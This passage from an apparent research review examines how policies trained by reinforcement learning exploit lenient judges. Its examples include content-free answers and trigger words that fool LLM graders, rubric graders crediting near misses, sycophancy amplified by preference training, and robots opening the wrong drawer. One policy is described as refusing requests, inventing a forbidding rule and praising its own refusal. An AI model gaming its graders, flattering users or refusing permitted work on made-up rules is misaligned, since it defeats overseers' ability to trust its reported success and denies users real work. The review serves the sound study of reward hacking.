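| BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Similarity and exploration bonus | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| BiMI and exploration bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

Agents did worse with the plain similarity reward than with no added reward in all three games. In Montezuma's Revenge, an old platform game, they even received the reward for falling off cliffs. BiMI tripled the Minigrid score and, combined with the exploration bonus, gave the best result in Montezuma's Revenge by a wide margin.

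The gains are smaller when compared with the exploration bonus alone. In Minigrid, adding BiMI to that bonus raised the score by only about two points. In Crafter, a survival game, every agent with a similarity reward did worse than an agent with no added reward. Huang and colleagues note that Crafter agents must repeat actions such as drinking water, and the frequency discount penalizes this repetition. They note that a fixed list of instructions also hindered the agents.

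BiMI also doesn't isolate the effect of false positives. It changes the size and number of the rewards as well as the threshold, so any of these could explain an improvement. The threshold is set using only real matches, so it directly controls the false-negative rate, but the false-positive rate still depends on how the agent fails.

### Why the two conclusions differ

Rad and colleagues draw a new random error each time the judge scores an answer. The judge doesn't reliably reward any wrong answer, so the policy has nothing to learn from one that passes by chance. In the game experiment, the false rewards are tied to particular states, and an agent that finds such a state can learn how to reach it again.

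The rewards also combine differently. In the coding theory, each attempt gets one verdict and is compared with other attempts at the same question, so a constant bonus for failure cancels out. In a game, rewards add up, and an agent can collect many false ones in a single attempt while still far from real progress. Removing a subgoal's reward only leaves the agent with the game's own reward for reaching the goal.

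Finally, the two comparisons hold different things equal. Rad and colleagues compared false positives with false negatives at the same J. Huang and colleagues applied the same error percentage to two groups of very different sizes, since a game has few subgoals and many irrelevant states. With 10 subgoals and 1,000 irrelevant states, a 10% error level would remove one reward worth 1 and add 100 rewards worth 0.1 each, or 10 in total. Huang and colleagues' experiment is therefore good evidence that small, fixed false rewards can mislead an agent, but poor evidence that a false positive does more harm than a false negative when both are equally common.

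### False positives in real test suites

Errors outside the laboratory are usually persistent. A set of unit tests that misses a bug once will miss it every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured how such errors affect training, with the main analysis fixed before the data were available.

MBPP has about three tests per problem, and MBPP+ later added about a hundred more. Zhang trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 problems. They differed only in the reward, which came from the original tests in one version and the extra tests in the other. Zhang ran each version five times for 400 steps and used the extra tests to score both on 292 new problems.

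The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training than the extra tests, but the resulting models were almost as good. Models trained on the extra tests finished 0.20 points ahead, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. This rules out a large average loss in absolute terms, but training improved the models by only about 1.6 to 2.9 points, so a loss of 0.74 points would still be a sizable part of the gain.

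There were also fewer real false positives than the count suggests. Zhang checked all 2,821 programs that had passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and found that 48% were wrong. In the other cases, likely causes of the failures included faulty extra tests, invalid inputs and time limits. The original tests, which accepted some wrong programs, were therefore being compared partly with tests that rejected acceptable ones.

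The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests stayed about the same during training, at 14.5% in the first quarter and 15.2% in the last. Zhang also found no increase in two other model families, even with training extended to 800 steps, though the test could have missed a moderate increase in one of them. The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs. A wrong program that passed earned the same reward as a right one, so the reward didn't favor wrong programs.

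Persistent false positives can therefore be fairly harmless. But these models were small and the training was short, and the bugs that went undetected were scattered across particular problems, with no single trick that would pass on all of them.

### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested what happens when such a trick exists. They trained two small language models to add and subtract decimal numbers. Both models start at about 20% correct and reach about 90% when trained with a perfect checker. The researchers then built specific errors into the checker.

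Moderate random errors delayed learning without much effect on the final result. Patterned false negatives did the same, even in an extreme case where the checker rejected every answer written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector. After that, both could earn rewards for correct sums. False negatives can still do lasting damage if the model cannot avoid them, for example when a checker rejects every answer to one type of question.

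Patterned false positives had more varied effects:

- **Accepting answers close to the right number.** The false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, because almost every wrong answer was now close enough to pass. Accuracy then stopped improving.
- **Accepting any answer containing "Certainly".** The model added the word and mostly continued to do the arithmetic properly. Gupta and Joshi put its final accuracy at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for training without errors.
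- **Accepting any answer containing "python".** The model began to write code in its answers and then invent the code's output. Accuracy fell to 0.6%.

The harm depended on what came with the trigger, since made-up program output replaces arithmetic and politeness doesn't interfere with it. The starting error rate predicted the harm poorly. When Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted near-answers, keeping only those above the right number or only those below it, false positives were less common at first but the final result was worse. The one-sided range apparently pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate.

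Hand-built triggers are simpler than the errors of a real judge, but Gupta and Joshi's survey also includes policies that collapsed under language-model judges.

### The exponential reweighting rule

A short calculation shows why patterned errors act differently from random ones. Training often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, to stop the model from changing too much. It then maximizes:

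average reward − β × distance from the starting policy

β sets the strength of the penalty. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln(new probability ÷ starting probability) over what the new policy does.

At the best possible policy, moving a little probability from one outcome to another can't improve the total. This requires reward − β × ln(new probability ÷ starting probability) to have the same value for every outcome. Rearranging gives the rule:

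new probability = starting probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Rad and colleagues give the same rule for a single training step, with the current policy in place of the starting policy.

A hypothetical policy succeeds 20% of the time, produces a near miss 20% of the time and fails plainly the other 60%. A lenient judge scores these outcomes 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. With β = 0.5, the multipliers are exp(1.8) = 6.05, exp(1.6) = 4.95 and exp(0.2) = 1.22. A stricter judge gives the same scores except for the near miss, which it scores 0.1.

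| Outcome | Before training | After training, near miss scored 0.8 | After training, near miss scored 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 20% | 41% | 55% |
| Near miss | 20% | 34% | 11% |
| Plain failure | 60% | 25% | 34% |

The policy trained on the lenient judge succeeds less often but has a higher average score (0.67 vs. 0.54), so choosing by score alone would select the worse policy. The false-positive rate also rises during training. If a score above 0.5 counts as acceptance, the lenient judge accepts 25% of failures at the start, because a quarter of them are near misses, and 57% after training.

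Training multiplies the ratio of successes to near misses by exp(score difference ÷ β). If successes score 0.1 higher than near misses, the ratio rises by only 22% when β = 0.5. If the scores are equal, the ratio doesn't change, and if near misses score higher, training makes successes less common relative to near misses.

The same rule can be used to compare random and patterned errors directly. Suppose the judge gives only 0 or 1, and the 20% of successes divide evenly between two methods, such as gripping an object from the left or from the right. The table shows how often the policy succeeds after training with the usual penalty and a weaker one.

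| Judge | J | Success, β = 0.5 | Success, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.0 | 65% | Over 99% |
| Rejects half of successes at random | 0.5 | 40% | 97% |
| Rejects every success by one method | 0.5 | 51% | Over 99% |
| Accepts a quarter of failures at random | 0.75 | 53% | Over 99% |
| Accepts every near miss | 0.75 | 42% | 50% |

The judge with the higher J produces the better policy when errors are random, but the worse one when they follow a pattern. A policy can avoid a predictable false negative by switching to the method the judge accepts, whereas a predictable false positive gives it another way to earn the full reward. Weakening the penalty doesn't help, because successes and near misses remain equally common however far training goes.

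The rule fits some of the experiments well. It predicts that if accepted failures earn the same reward as successes, they will stay a constant share of everything accepted, which is close to what Zhang found. It also predicts that accuracy will level off when near-answers earn the full reward, as it did in the arithmetic experiment.

The rule doesn't predict the collapse with "python". Correct answers without the word also earned the full reward, so under the rule their ratio to the Python answers would have stayed constant. The rule assumes that training can raise or lower each outcome's probability separately. In a real model, some changes are much easier to train than others, and starting to write code is easier than learning to add decimals reliably.

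The damage also depends on how common an accepted failure is when training starts. The rule multiplies starting probabilities, so a failure that the policy never produces keeps a probability of zero, however generously the judge would score it. Egashira and colleagues saw something similar with trigger phrases. Among phrases that tended to accompany wrong answers, rare ones became rarer and did no harm, while common ones led to collapse.

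## How do language-model policies learn to exploit a lenient judge?

Language models usually begin a worked solution with a stock phrase. A policy has to learn almost nothing new to stop after that phrase and submit an answer that contains no solution. If a judge accepts such answers, training can quickly make them common.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered by accident that a policy had learned to exploit its judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The judge received each question, the policy's answer and a reference answer, and returned yes or no. During training, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). The trained model answered 94% of 5,000 new questions with the same introductory phrase, and most of its other answers were similar phrases. The judge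 marked about 90% of these answers correct.

The policy may have given up on answering because stopping after the first phrase earned the reward about 90% of the time. A real attempt earns the reward only if the judge accepts its result, so a policy that gets half of the questions right earns it about half of the time, or somewhat more often if the judge is lenient.

### Content-free answers and other judges

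Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of judges ten content-free answers, each a blank, a punctuation mark or a short introductory phrase. The questions came from five test sets in mathematics and general reasoning, and the judges always had the reference answer. The last column shows the highest rate for any one answer on any one test set.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
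| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| 7B judge trained on 160,000 graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Repaired judge, 32B | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| Repaired judge, 7B | 0.1% | 2.9% |

An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. On 500 normal answers, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders almost as well as GPT-4o did, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 compared with 0.90 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

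Larger judges weren't safer either. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the 7B and 14B models combined low false-positive rates with good agreement, but false-positive rates rose again at 32B and 72B. Zhao and colleagues suggest that large models solve the question themselves, then compare the reference with their own solution instead of the submitted answer. This explanation has some support. Removing the question from the prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate from 88% to zero on school arithmetic, but only from 62% to 50% on one of the general reasoning sets.

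### The repaired judge

To build a more resistant judge, Zhao and colleagues started with an existing set of 160,000 graded answers. They picked 20,000 of its questions at random and had GPT-4o mini write a step-by-step solution to each. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, which usually just restates the task, and labeled it a wrong answer. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on all 180,000 examples.

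The 7B version of the repaired judge agreed with human graders as closely as GPT-4o did, so the repair hadn't made it strict about everything. The judge also learned to reject bare punctuation marks and introductory phrases, even though the added examples included none of the ten test answers.

However, the 20,000 extra examples explain only part of the drop. A judge trained from the same starting model on the original 160,000 examples alone had an average rate of 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the untrained model (which also used a different prompt). Adding the 20,000 examples lowered the rate from 1.1% to 0.1%.

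The near-zero rate covers ten answers of a kind Zhao and colleagues already knew about. They didn't train a policy against the repaired judge, so the result doesn't show whether training would find other answers that the judge accepts. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) used an automated search to collect many more strings that judges accept. The repaired 7B judge accepted at least one of these strings as a complete answer on 2–10% of questions, depending on the test set. It accepted none when the strings came at the end of a wrong solution.

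Newer open models did no better on the original ten answers. At least one of the ten passed on 79–98% of questions with Qwen3-30B as the judge and 33–99% with Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 14–93% with the older Qwen2.5-7B. These figures aren't comparable with the averages in the table, because a question counts if the judge accepts even one of the ten answers. Neither study tested a proprietary model released in 2026.

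Li, Wu and Liu also tested a hardened judge in training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-30B to reject strings from their search, then trained a very small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on mathematics problems with each version of the judge. Five of the ten runs with the ordinary judge collapsed, meaning the judge accepted at least 200 wrong answers out of 8,000. Across these runs and a similar set on school arithmetic, 88% of the false positives were empty answers. With the hardened judge, none of the ten runs collapsed, and the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42.

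A judge can do well on a test of fixed strings and still be exploited during training. In a further experiment, one specialized verifier accepted at least one of the strings on fewer than 4% of questions in every test set, yet all five training runs that used it as the reward collapsed. When a solution broke off before reaching an answer, the verifier supplied its own answer and accepted the solution.

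### Reward and outcome in multimodal training

Images give a policy more ways to earn reward without doing the task, because a cheap text-based reward can't check what a picture shows. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, built a sandbox from nine sets of safety questions. A model sees an image and a request, and should answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. Yao and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL models of four sizes with three rewards:

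- The outcome-only reward scores the form of the response and strongly favors refusing.
- The answer-aware reward also looks for keywords from a reference answer.
- The evidence-aware reward also looks for keywords about the image and penalizes invented details.

A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, served as the "oracle" for the true outcome. It flagged responses as reward hacking and scored each one from 0 to 10 alongside the starting model's response. The table covers clear-cut requests.

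| Model size | Hacking, outcome-only | Hacking, answer-aware | Hacking, evidence-aware | Worse than before training, answer-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% | 40.0% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% | 35.3% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 41.7% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% | 26.4% |

With the outcome-only reward, the 2B model's reward kept rising while its quality fell to about one point below the starting model's. At 32B, quality was 0.64 points below the starting model's, and 55% of responses were worse than before training. The answer-aware reward improved average quality at every size, but by less than half a point. Adding checks for image-related keywords made reward hacking slightly more common, probably because a policy can mention objects without using the image.

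Yao and colleagues looked for failures that become rewarded through training by considering only the responses that earned more reward than the starting model's response to the same request. The newly rewarded failure rate is the share of these responses that the oracle flags. Suppose the oracle flags 40 of 100 responses, and training raised the reward on 50 of the 100, including 25 that were flagged. The overall hacking rate is then 40% and the newly rewarded failure rate is 50%, so failures are overrepresented among the responses that gained reward.

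Yao and colleagues found this pattern at 2B and 32B with both the outcome-only and the answer-aware reward, and concluded that training creates failures. The measure doesn't quite establish that, because it doesn't account for whether the starting model's response was also a failure. The drop in quality with the outcome-only reward is better evidence that training did damage.

The oracle is a model from the same family as the policies, so it may share their blind spots. A test on chart questions is easier to interpret because it measured accuracy. When only format was rewarded, the reward grew 4.7-fold and accuracy only 1.1-fold.

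### Training on rubric graders

Yao and colleagues' main rewards were simple rules. For open-ended questions, developers often use a language model to grade answers against a rubric, a list of criteria that an answer either meets or doesn't. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong grader. Wrong acceptances made up about 10% of the weak grader's verdicts in medicine and about 20% in science, compared with about 5% of the strong grader's verdicts in both. The weak grader was GPT-4o mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models then rescored the answers.

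With the weak grader, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then leveled off. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria the policy had just started to receive credit for. The share of these new credits that all three panel members rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, this share stayed between 15% and 28%.

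Part of that rise may occur because the policy has stopped improving. Many new credits will then come from borderline criteria on which the grader's verdict changes from one checkpoint to the next, so a larger share of them would be wrong even without further exploitation. Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, are clearer evidence of harm. The policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong grader kept improving.

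The grader mostly gave wrong credit to near misses. Of 53,447 cases, 36% met only part of a criterion, 35% left a required point unstated, and 29% were related to the criterion but too imprecise. These proportions hardly changed during training, so the policy mainly produced more of the failures the grader already accepted. The strong grader made the same kinds of mistakes about a seventh as often.

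Accurate grading also doesn't help with qualities the rubric leaves out. On 78% of prompts, judges who didn't see the rubric preferred the original model even to the one trained with the strong grader, according to Gupta and Joshi. The trained model's answers were more complete but less concise and less factually correct.

An answer can also gain credit by asserting that it is correct. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that a rubric judge could give such answers high scores, and that scores fell when a revised prompt required the judge to quote supporting text for each criterion. For one trained model, all eight answers got full marks on 41% of questions, so the rubric score could no longer rank them.

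### When a second judge accepts the answers too

Comparing the training judge with a stronger one is a common way to detect exploitation. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a judge with a fixed bias shifts all its scores by the same amount. Such a bias can explain a constant gap between two judges, but not a rise in one judge's scores while the other's fall. Divergence during training is therefore better evidence of exploitation than a gap at the end. Agreement between the judges doesn't rule out exploitation, because both can be wrong.

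In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used scores from a "gold-standard" judge, gpt-oss-120b, to train smaller judges, then trained policies against those. Policies learned to exploit the smaller judges that gave a score without reasoning first. Most eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from these judges, while their scores from the gold-standard judge fell. Making the smaller judges larger only delayed the fall.

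When the small judges had been trained on the gold-standard judge's reasoning, both scores rose together. But one policy, based on Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to refuse the request, invent a rule that forbade it and add a favorable review of the refusal. Liu and colleagues read 100 of its outputs and found this strategy in all of them. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

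### Rewarding agreement with the user

Some reward models are lenient towards wrong answers that repeat a user's mistake. A model that tends to give such answers is called sycophantic. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training on human preferences strengthens this tendency. In such training, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy then learns to score well with the reward model.

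Suppose a user states a false belief and the untrained policy agrees with it in a share p of its responses. The exponential reweighting rule gives every response a weight that grows with its reward. If a is the average weight of agreeing responses and c that of correcting ones, then:

agreement after training = p × a ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × c)

Agreement rises whenever a is larger than c. If a is 50% larger than c, training raises a policy's agreement rate from 50% to 60%, but from 2% to only about 3%. Training therefore increases sycophancy most when the model is unsure.

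When training is gentle, a model learns to agree more often if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones. The average depends on how strongly people prefer agreeing responses as well as how often. Suppose people favor the agreeing response by 60 to 40 in nine comparisons out of ten, but reject it by 99 to 1 in the tenth. If the reward model fits these choices exactly, the average log-odds of preferring agreement determine the average reward gap. Here they are slightly negative, so correcting responses get the higher average reward.

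Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models score agreeing with the user above correcting them, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then had a policy write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of responses grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement scored higher on average and decreased on the others.

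This test selects among responses instead of training a policy, but a model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its starting point. Preference training doesn't have to increase sycophancy overall, since the reward favored correction on most prompts. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work on 17 models in which alignment tuning increased sycophancy, while scaling and reasoning training made models more resistant to it.

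### Telling the outcomes apart

Training against a flawed judge can produce empty output, polished wrong answers or real improvement, and the training judge's score rises in all three cases. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak grader, that score was highest at or near the final checkpoint, long after the panel's score had peaked.

A collapse into empty output is the easiest to spot, because answers become very short and nearly identical. But length alone can be misleading, since two of Li, Wu and Liu's ten runs with the hardened judge also ended in very short answers, without many false positives. Reading a sample of the answers would show whether they are empty. One healthy run doesn't prove that a judge is safe, because only half of the runs with the ordinary judge in the same study collapsed.

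Polished wrong answers keep a normal length, so detecting them requires a check the policy can't influence, such as held-out questions with known answers or human grading. Gupta and Joshi cite a policy whose accuracy on school arithmetic fell from 71% to 31% when a model that scores reasoning steps supplied the reward. Rewording the answers is another useful test because it changes the style but not the substance. In another study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, 43% of a policy's gain in reward disappeared after rewording.

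Training with a flawed judge can still produce real improvement, measured as a higher score on an independent check. Gupta and Joshi describe one study in which training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved the policy, while training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left it worse than before. A policy can also improve and exploit the judge in the same run. Mahmoud and colleagues' policy kept three quarters of its peak HealthBench gain even though the weak grader credited more and more wrong answers. Random rewards alone can improve some models, so attributing a higher benchmark score to the judge requires a comparison run with random rewards.

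## How do robot policies learn to exploit a lenient detector?

A robot that starts from random movements can learn to exploit a lenient judge by trial and error, but it first has to find a behavior that looks right on camera, whereas a language model can use a phrase it already produces. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots on 40 tasks, such as opening a drawer, pressing a button or picking up a can. The robots' only reward was a vision-language model's score. They had no demonstrations to copy and never received the true outcome.

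The paper introduces an 8-billion-parameter reward model, also called SOLE-R1. At each step, the model receives recent camera frames and the instruction, writes a short account of what has changed, and outputs a progress score between −100 and 100. Schroeder and colleagues compared it with GPT-5 and two Gemini models, which they prompted for the same kind of score, and with several smaller models built to reward robots.

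Robots trained with SOLE-R1 as the reward reached a success rate of at least 50% on 24 of the 40 tasks, compared with 7 for GPT-5 and 5 for Gemini. The smaller reward models, including Robometer and RoboReward, produced almost no success outside a few tasks in one simulator. All these counts are somewhat generous, because an attempt passed if it met the success condition at any moment, even if the robot lifted a can and then dropped it.

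### Perceived and true success

To find out why training failed, Schroeder and colleagues compared perceived success with true success for each task's final policy. Perceived success is the highest progress score in an attempt, averaged over attempts. True success is the same average for the ground-truth reward, which the robot never received. They classify a failure as reward hacking if perceived success is high and true success is low. If both are low, they call it signal-limited, meaning the reward was too flat or noisy to learn from.

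When GPT-5 and Gemini scored the robots' progress, most failures were reward hacking, in which the robots found behaviors that earned high scores while true success stayed near zero. Most failures with SOLE-R1 were instead signal-limited. The robot might hover near an object, tap a handle repeatedly, or regrasp something without moving it, and the score stayed low throughout.

This comparison has two weaknesses. It uses the peak score, so one inflated frame is enough to make a whole attempt look successful, and a noisy reward model will seem easier to exploit than a steady one. It also omits the same figure for the untrained robot, so a high score could come from a detector that overrates almost anything, including random movement. Learned exploitation is the likelier explanation because reinforcement learning favors whatever scores well, but a comparison before and after training would have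 been better evidence.

Schroeder and colleagues also reviewed 100 rollouts by hand and gave each failure one main cause.

| Main error of the reward model | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a success that the images contradict | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Gives credit because the scene looks nearly done | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Misses a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
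| Can't settle the object's state from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

The general-purpose models often counted a hidden object as lifted, or a gripper near an object as grasping it. The Gemini models did this despite being prompted to estimate conservatively when unsure. Every model received its own previous score at each step, so an early overestimate may have carried into later scores.

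SOLE-R1's most common errors come from the timing and occlusion gaps described earlier. It tended to give a low score when the view was unclear, which made it harder to exploit. But a robot learning to grasp has to go through many near misses first, and if none of them is rewarded, it may never achieve a real grasp.

SOLE-R1's training data seem to account for part of its resistance. They included attempts in which random actions had knocked a simulated robot off course, so the model had seen grippers that reached a handle and never pulled it. When Schroeder and colleagues left these attempts out and kept only good demonstrations and partly reversed videos, reward hacking rose substantially. Removing general training data about space and time also increased it. Removing the written reasoning mostly flattened the scores instead.

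The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini is not entirely equal, because SOLE-R1 had special training and saw both an outside camera and the robot's wrist camera, while the general-purpose models saw two frames from the outside camera. Schroeder and colleagues chose that input because it worked best for those models in a test on ten simple tasks. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro date from 2025, and newer models may be harder to exploit.

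### False positives during training

*Robometer* reports a direct count of false positives while a robot was learning. Its reward model, also called Robometer, was trained on more than a million videos, mostly of robots, and outputs a progress score and a probability of success for every frame. It was also trained to choose which of two attempts better completed an instruction, which let it learn from failed attempts that nobody had scored.

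The test used a real robot arm and a pretrained policy that already moved a bowl from a dish rack to the table in 20% of attempts. The reward model supplied the reward and also ended any attempt it classified as a success. After about 40 minutes of training, the policy succeeded in 17 of 20 trials (85%) with Robometer as the reward model and 11 of 20 (55%) with the smaller version of RoboReward.

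During training, RoboReward labeled 51 attempts as successes, but 45 of them were failures. Robometer labeled 18 as successes, all correctly. Many of RoboReward's false positives were the wrong-object errors already mentioned, which ended the attempt early and gave the policy a reward. The policy still improved, perhaps because many of these errors didn't come from a single behavior that was easy to learn. Each detector judged the attempts of the policy it was training, so the two counts come from different videos.

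In a second task, the arm had to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on. The starting policy often dropped the corn near the pot, and RoboReward often gave this false success the full score, which moved the robot on to the lid. After training with RoboReward, the policy dropped corn into various parts of the dish rack and completed the whole task no more often than before (20%). After training with Robometer, it completed the task 70% of the time.

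Robometer had no false positives on the bowl task, but on 100 recorded attempts at seven other tasks, it accepted about 23% of failures and rejected about 30% of successes, averaged over the tasks.

### Opening the wrong drawer

Exploitation is fairly easy to notice when the score climbs and the robot still can't do the task, but harder to notice when true success rises too. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where both rise. A simulated arm must open a cabinet's middle drawer by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer starts partly open. A failed attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulls the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further.

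The starting policy, trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and had a wrong-object failure in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then trained it with reinforcement learning for 5,040 attempts per run. In the main runs, the reward was Robometer's estimate, at the end of the attempt, of the probability of success. In the control runs, it was the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. Everything else was the same, so any difference in outcome must come from the reward.

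The table shows the average change in percentage points, measured on 512 test attempts per policy.

| Reward used in training | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's measurement | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |

After training with Robometer as the reward, the policy opened the wrong drawer 25% of the time and succeeded 27% of the time. All five runs showed an increase in wrong-object failures. Compared with the control, Robometer increased these failures by 9.2 percentage points (95% interval roughly 5 to 13). Three more runs per reward gave a similar result.

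The last row of the table uses the reward from the bowl experiment, which penalizes the robot for every step until the detector reports success. In attempts from a related experiment, that detector reported success for 89% of wrong-object failures and 73% of real successes. It also reported success sooner for the failures, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 for the real successes. Pulling the wrong drawer was therefore a faster and more reliable way to end the penalty.

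Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different starting policy and drawer layout, and compared each test attempt before and after training. Over five Robometer runs, 302 failures in which the robot had opened little or nothing became successes, and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes. Training mostly replaced failures in which the robot had opened little or nothing with attempts that opened either the right drawer or a wrong one.

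The effect also appeared on a physical robot. Luo and colleagues built a matching cabinet and ran the simulation-trained policies on it without further training. Each row below covers 120 trials. The last row uses a repaired reward, which is explained later.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with the simulator's measurement | 20.0% | 10.0% |
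| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with the repaired Robometer reward | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The 14.2-point gap between the Robometer policies and the control has a wide interval, about 4 to 25 points, but every Robometer run had more wrong-object failures than every control run. No policy was trained on the physical cabinet, so these trials test how well the learned behavior transfers to a real robot.

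### Why the usual checks passed

Before training with a reward model, developers usually check that it can tell successes from failures. A standard measure, which Chen used for RoboJev, is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, and guessing gives 0.5.

On the starting policy's 512 attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, which looks good. But there were 424 failures, and only 72 of them were wrong-object failures. Against those 72, Robometer's AUROC was 0.539, little better than guessing. Against the other 352, it was 0.914. The overall figure is the average of the two, weighted by the number of failures of each kind:

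overall AUROC = 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850

The easy failures make up 83% of all failures, so the hard ones can hardly affect the overall AUROC. It would still have been 0.76 even if every wrong-object failure had scored above every success.

The other usual check is whether true success rises during training. It did, because successes scored well above average. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures, about 0.18 for other failures, and 0.32 for all attempts together. By the exponential reweighting rule from the section on training, gentle training makes an outcome more common if its average reward is above the overall average. This applies to both successes and wrong-object failures, so training can spread the wrong-drawer mistake even if the reward model scores the right drawer higher, as long as the wrong drawer scores better than the aimless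 attempts it replaces.

Luo and colleagues tested how well the rule predicts the size of the change by reweighting the starting policy's attempts until the average reward had risen as much as it did in training. This predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures. The actual increases over all eight Robometer runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points. The predictions were much less accurate for some other rewards. For example, with a classifier trained on labeled attempts, the rule predicted a 33-point increase in success, but the actual increase was 16 points. The rule can only reweight what the starting policy already does, while training also changes how well the robot does it, so the predicted direction is more reliable than the predicted size.

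Stronger selection can produce the more familiar kind of reward hacking, in which true success falls and anyone tracking it would notice. In a separate experiment, Luo and colleagues left the policy unchanged and trained only a selector that chose among 24 fixed noise patterns, each of which made the robot behave differently. With Robometer as the reward and GRPO as the algorithm, the selector settled on the highest-scoring patterns, which mostly made the robot open the wrong drawer. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4. In the other, wrong-object failures rose from 14 to 53 and successes fell from 10 to 4.

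### A detector that ignores which drawer

Luo and colleagues used Robometer to rescore 3,584 attempts, changing the instruction but keeping the videos the same. When the instruction named the upper drawer instead of the middle one, attempts that had opened the middle drawer should have lost their high scores, but their average rose from 0.68 to 0.75. The wrong-object failures had opened the upper drawer, so they now matched the instruction, yet their average stayed around 0.6. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, every average fell below 0.02. Robometer's score thus depended on the kind of task, but hardly on which drawer the instruction named. RoboReward-8B had the same weakness.

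Both models had trained on videos paired with the wrong instruction, which should have taught them to check the object. But Robometer's mismatched pairs come from tasks across its dataset, so the instruction and the video usually differ in many ways. Luo and colleagues recommend adding harder examples, in which the robot performs the same action on a different object in the same scene.

This may also explain why Robometer made no false positives on the bowl task. A bowl looks different from the other things on a cluttered table, whereas a cabinet's drawers differ mainly in position. In another task, Robometer gave low scores when the robot stacked a blue cube instead of a red one, but much higher scores when the wrong cube was nearly the same red.

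### Predicting the exploit before training

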